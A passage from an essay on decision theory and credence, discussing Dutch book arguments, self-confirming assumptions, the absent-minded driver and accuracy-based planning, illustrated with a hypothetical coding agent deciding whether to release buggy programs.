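and they should pay no more than 50p. The first group bets like someone with a credence of 2/3 in tails, and the second like someone with a credence of 1/2. The difference comes entirely from what they value, since both calculations use the same fair coin. Dutch book arguments therefore can't tell us which credence a copy should have until we know how the copies value each other's gains. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

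Armstrong also considers agents that aren't identical but may both assume some connection between their decisions. The assumption is "self-confirming" if believing it leads them to make it true. Such an assumption offers a way out of Hedden's dilemma. Suppose the coding agent and its successor both assume that they will either accept all the bets they are offered or refuse them all. Each then compares a loss of about $4.98 with no loss and refuses, which makes the assumption true. They avoid the guaranteed loss even though one still has a credence of 0.75 and the other 0.65. Avoiding such a loss therefore doesn't require conditionalization, as long as the states can coordinate their actions.

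### Useful beliefs and rational beliefs

A good policy may not require any particular belief. The driver could continue with probability 2/3 without having any opinion about which exit he has reached. If he does have one, his credence may change in a way that conditionalization can't explain, even if he follows the best plan. Before he sets off, he is certain that the next exit is the first. When he gets there, his credence that it is the first falls to 3/5. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change in this way without new information.

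A policy can also make a belief useful when the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose a coding agent releases a program whenever its credence in a serious bug is below 0.4, but its owner wants a release only when the risk is below 0.1. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, training the agent to have a credence of 0.5 would prevent a release the owner doesn't want. The training would improve the agent's behavior by making its belief worse. It would be better to lower the release threshold to 0.1.

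Greaves and Wallace's argument avoids this problem because their believer aims only to maximize accuracy. The plan then gives each later state the credence that the planner's prior supports, given the evidence that state has about its situation. If the prior is reasonable, the resulting belief is rational as well as useful. This holds even if the later state didn't make the plan and isn't the same believer as the one that did. The later state could reach the same credence by applying the same prior to its present evidence, as Hedden recommends.

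If the prior is poor, following the plan can be a mistake. Suppose 65% of programs that fail the test have the bug, and the developers retrained the agent because they knew this. The retrained agent's credence of 0.65 is then better than the planned 0.75, even though the change allows a bookie to take $5 from the owner. The owner can keep the correction and avoid the loss by closing the agent's open bets before the retraining.
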